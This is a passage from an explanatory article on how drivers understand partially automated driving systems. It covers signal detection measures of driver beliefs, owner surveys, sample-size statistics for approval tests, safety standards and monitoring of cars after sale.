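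Pradhan and colleagues give four possible reasons why a driver who wants to switch the system on might instead press "Res+", the button that resumes or raises the set speed.

| Why the driver pressed Res+ | Is the mental model wrong? |
|---|---|
| Thought that it switched the system on | Yes, about what the button does |
| Thought that the speed had to be set first | Yes, about the order of the steps |
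| Bumped it by accident | No |
| Meant to press the on/off button | Not necessarily |

A single wrong press does not distinguish between these reasons, but repeated ones can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of drivers have a false belief about the button and press it wrongly 90% of the time, while the others do so by accident 5% of the time. After one wrong press, the chance that a driver has the false belief is

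0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

After two in a row, it is about 94%.

The same five states can describe the stopped van. If the software filters the van out, the system stays in "engaged with no vehicle ahead". A driver who sees the van may assume that the system has moved to "engaged behind another vehicle" and is about to slow down. The driver's error is failing to brake, so a researcher who counted only wrong button presses would miss it.

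Pradhan and colleagues suggest that researchers could use errors to assess drivers' mental models during an experiment, possibly in real time. They have not tried the method on drivers, so it is not known how often each possible reason for an error is the correct one.

### Two drivers with the same score

Most surveys report the percentage of questions that drivers answer correctly. This can hide a difference that matters a great deal for safety.

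A test could present drivers with 20 traffic situations, 10 that the car can handle and 10 that it can't. An optimistic driver says the car will cope with all 10 that it can handle, but also with 6 that it can't. A sceptical driver says it will cope with only 4 of those it can handle and none of the others. Both get 14 answers right and score 70%. The sceptic may brake unnecessarily or leave the system off, whereas the optimist trusts the car in six situations where it will fail, possibly including one with a stopped van.

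Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates two things that the percentage combines. Discrimination is how well a person can tell the two kinds of situation apart. Bias is a general leaning towards one answer. Both depend on the hit rate H, the share of manageable situations in which the driver says the car will cope, and the false alarm rate F, the share of unmanageable ones in which the driver says the same:

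discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone guessing has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "the car will cope". Because z is infinite for 0% and 100%, researchers often add 0.5 to the number of "will cope" answers and 1 to the number of situations. This changes the optimist's hit rate from 10/10 to 10.5/11, or about 95%.

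| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Says the car will cope where it can | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Says the car will cope where it cannot | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Percentage correct | 70% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Bias (c) | −0.96 | +0.96 |

The two drivers are equally good at telling the situations apart and have exactly opposite biases.

Huang and He (2023), in *Using Sensitivity and Bias in Signal Detection Theory to Predict Proportion Correctness*, simulated thousands of surveys to find out how sensitivity and bias relate to the percentage of correct answers. When true and false statements were equally common, bias had no effect on the percentage correct. When most statements were true, respondents who tended to agree scored higher without knowing more. Percentages from two surveys are therefore comparable only if both have the same mix of true and false statements.

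Even d′ and c do not show which answers were wrong. A driver who is right about 19 situations and wrong only about stopped vehicles has a high d′ but may still wait too long behind the van.

### A survey of 287 Chinese owners

Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model*, applied these measures to owners of cars with newer Level 2 functions, such as automatic lane changes. The owners, about half of whom drove Teslas, rated their agreement with 49 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Thirty-four of the statements were true and 15 were false, so someone who agreed with all of them would have got 69% right.

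The last two columns of the table below give the agreement rates that correspond to the average d′ and c. These rates are approximate because the researchers' method also accounted for how strongly people agreed.

| Topic | Average d′ | Average c | Agreement with true statements | Agreement with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.4 | −1.1 | 90% | 82% |
| Lane centring | 0.3 | −0.9 | 85% | 77% |
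| Newer functions | 0.2 | −1.1 | 88% | 84% |
| Limits | 0.4 | −0.8 | 84% | 73% |

The owners could barely tell true statements from false ones and agreed with most of each. Those who trusted the system more were more inclined to believe that it had a given function, but trust was not linked to how well they could tell true statements from false ones on any topic.

Huang and colleagues interpret people's bias toward agreeing with statements about the system's functions as a tendency to overestimate it. This is less certain because people also readily agreed with statements about its limits, including false ones, and agreeing that the car has a limit means thinking less of it. Some of them may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

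*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023) analyses the same responses and gives another reason for caution. Of the 781 people who completed the survey, the researchers excluded 268 for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and other careless respondents may have remained. Men made up 91% of the final sample. The analysis sorted the owners into four groups by their scores and found that only 27 (9%) had a relatively strong understanding of both adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Their understanding was strong compared with that of the other owners, but the analysis did not compare it with what a driver needs to know to supervise safely.

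DeGuzman and Donmez handled the problem of agreement better. They asked whether the system could do some things and whether it would have difficulty with others, then recoded the answers so that "yes" always meant the system was capable. This makes a habit of agreeing less likely to look like optimism. Owners of cars with adaptive cruise control were no better than people who had never used it at telling what the system could do from what it couldn't, but they leaned towards thinking it capable (c = −0.10), while non-owners leaned the other way (+0.10). Owning the system may have made people more optimistic, or optimists may have been more likely to buy it.

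DeGuzman and Donmez also found that participants were more likely to make the dangerous mistake of overestimating the system. They answered 39% to 45% of questions wrong where an error meant overestimating it, compared with less than 25% where an error meant underestimating it.

It is still unclear which score best predicts how people drive. Huang, Yan and He (2023), in *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Signal Detection Theory*, write that they cannot choose between the measures without linking them to road safety. An approval test based on any questionnaire score would have the same weakness.

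### What an approval test would need

A more direct test would be to let drivers use the car and see whether they step in. Testers should first state a claim that the result could prove wrong, such as "When the car does not respond to a stationary vehicle on a dry motorway, fewer than 5% of drivers will hit it." The claim should also specify the speed, the distance at which the vehicle becomes visible, and how long drivers have used the system.

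The participants should resemble the people who will drive the car, including older drivers and those who borrow it without reading the manual. The event has to be a surprise, because a driver who knows what is coming will be ready to brake. A second group should face the same event while driving manually, so the authority can tell how many collisions the automation caused.

The pass threshold determines how many drivers the test needs. Suppose that 5% of all drivers would fail. The chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is 0.95ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% fail, a test without failures needs enough drivers to bring this chance below 5%:

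n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 drivers. If one of them fails, the result no longer supports the claim, so a carmaker might prefer to plan a larger test that allows for a failure.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Drivers needed if none may fail | Drivers needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% fail | 29 | 46 |
| Fewer than 5% fail | 59 | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% fail | 299 | 473 |

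A good system can easily fail the smaller test. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of 59 successes in a row is only 0.98⁵⁹, or 30%. A carmaker may then want to try again, but with enough attempts even a system that does not meet the claim will pass, so the authority should fix the number of drivers in advance and count every test.

The same statistics help to interpret existing results. On the Swedish test track, 21 of the 76 drivers whose cars did not brake hit the object. The share was p = 21/76 ≈ 28%, but another 76 drivers would probably have produced a different figure. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

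[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is 76 and z is now the fixed number 1.96. The interval runs from about 19% to 39%. It covers only the luck of the draw, and not the possibility that Volvo employees on a test track behave differently from customers on a motorway.

The authority would have to choose an acceptable failure rate itself, because statistics cannot determine one. A 5% rate might be tolerable if drivers almost never met a stopped vehicle that the car ignored, but not if they met one every month. The authority would therefore need to estimate how often this happens before choosing a threshold.

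### Controllability, foreseeable misuse and safety cases

Carmakers already test whether drivers can cope with some kinds of failure. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, they assess how "controllable" a fault is, meaning how likely the people involved are to avoid harm. One accepted approach is to stage the fault with 20 drivers. If all 20 cope, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would. By the calculation above, up to about 14% could still fail.

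A controllability test usually involves a fault that the driver can feel, such as a sudden pull on the steering. But if a car's designers decided that it should filter out stationary objects at high speed, a car that does not respond to a stationary van is working as intended, and the driver feels nothing unusual.

A different standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either from limits in the design or from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Such misuse includes using a motorway system on a country road and failing to supervise the car, which leaves nobody ready to deal with its mistakes. After so many studies of drivers who look away or wait for the car to act, a carmaker would struggle to argue that either behaviour was unforeseeable. "Misuse" is an awkward term, though, for what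 a driver does when they watch the road but expect the car to brake because it always has.

The results of a driver test could form part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the stopped van, the argument might look like this:

- The car fails to respond to a stationary vehicle no more than a stated number of times per million kilometres. The evidence comes from tests of the car.
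- When it does fail, fewer than 5% of drivers hit the vehicle. The evidence comes from tests with drivers.
- The resulting crash rate is acceptable compared with driving by hand.
- The carmaker will find out if any of this stops being true.

Writing the argument down this way makes it obvious when the second claim has no evidence. UNECE treats the driver's involvement as compensating for some of the car's limits, whereas a safety case would have to demonstrate that it does. But the carmaker usually writes the safety case and has an interest in a favourable conclusion, so someone independent needs to check it for flaws.

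Some researchers have moved towards such tests. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, where Wiggerich works, began with a checklist covering manuals, displays and driver monitoring, developed with experts from Euro NCAP's test laboratories. Wiggerich wanted to add measures of how people behave and what they think their role is, because a checklist cannot capture what drivers learn from the way a car moves.

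### Surprise, habit and software updates

A driver who has been surprised by a stopped van will be looking for the next one. Each participant therefore provides only one useful result, so testing five hazards with 59 drivers each requires 295 people.

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard simulator test for Level 3 systems that collects more data from each participant by repeating takeover requests, although the requests then no longer come as a surprise. The driver does another task while the car travels at 100 km/h. The car asks the driver to take over twelve times in about 15 minutes, usually because a barrier has appeared 221 metres ahead, which leaves eight seconds. The driver has to decide whether to change lanes, in which direction, and whether to brake first for a car approaching from behind. Four of the requests need no lane change, so that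 drivers cannot just change lanes every time.

This method is good for comparing two displays, and its developers intend it for use during development, not for final approval. It cannot replace a surprise event at Level 2, because the driver always receives a request and soon learns to expect more, so only the first of the 12 events is close to a surprise.

Habit is harder to deal with. Researchers often choose novices so that everyone starts from the same point. Manser and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who had used a Level 2 system. After approval, however, people who are used to their cars will do most of the driving. Among the Chinese owners, Huang and colleagues found that those who had owned their cars for at least a year were more inclined to believe claims about what the newer functions could do, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A test of novices could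 therefore make a car look safer than it will be, or less safe if experienced drivers have learned where it fails.

A carmaker could lend cars to participants for a few weeks before the surprise event. This would be expensive, and an authority would have to allow the cars on the road before approving them. Owners of an older version are easier to find, but they formed their habits with a system that may behave differently.

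Versions of the same system can differ considerably. Wiggerich compares a BMW system in the 2016 5 Series, which did not slow down for bends or roundabouts, with a later generation in the 2019 3 Series, which did. At a roundabout, drivers using the newer system still had to judge whether another car was coming, but no longer had a foot on the brake while doing so. By taking over the easier task of slowing down, the system may have made that judgment harder.

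*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* points out that carmakers can now use software updates to change functions in cars already on the road. A test of last year's software may reveal little about how people will supervise this year's. Repeating the whole test after every update would be impractical, but it would be reasonable to repeat it after updates that change the driver's tasks or the car's braking behavior. This includes updates that make braking more reliable, because drivers may respond by watching less.

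### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring cars after sale avoids several of these problems. The drivers are real owners, the software is the current version, and nobody has to stage a surprise. Monitoring can also measure events too rare for any experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once every ten years each car fails to respond to a stopped vehicle and its driver must avoid it. A fleet of 200,000 cars would have 20,000 such events a year. If 5% of them ended in a collision, the carmaker could measure that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

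Finding those events would take some work, because a car that has not detected a van cannot record that it missed one. The car could save data whenever the driver brakes or swerves sharply while the automation is on, and analysts could use the video to find out why. They would also need a random sample of ordinary driving, or they would learn only about drivers who reacted late. A brief on-screen question after parking could show some of what drivers believe, such as whether they expect the car to brake for stopped traffic.

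Monitoring can protect people only if the carmaker and the authority agree beforehand on how to respond to bad results. They might agree to reduce the system's top speed, return to the previous software or switch off hands-free driving. The authority also needs access to the data, because a carmaker that is the only one to have it can choose which figures to publish. Owners may object to a car that sends video of their trips to a company or a government.

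An authority could combine monitoring with gradual approval, allowing a few thousand cars at first and more once their drivers had several months of experience. The first owners would then provide the evidence about habit that a test of novices cannot. But they would bear the risk along with everyone around them, including people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, such as someone in a broken-down car.

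This is a strong reason to test drivers before sale as well, even if the test is small. If 28% of drivers would hit a stopped vehicle, as on the Swedish test track, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all avoid it is 0.72²⁰, or about 1 in 700.
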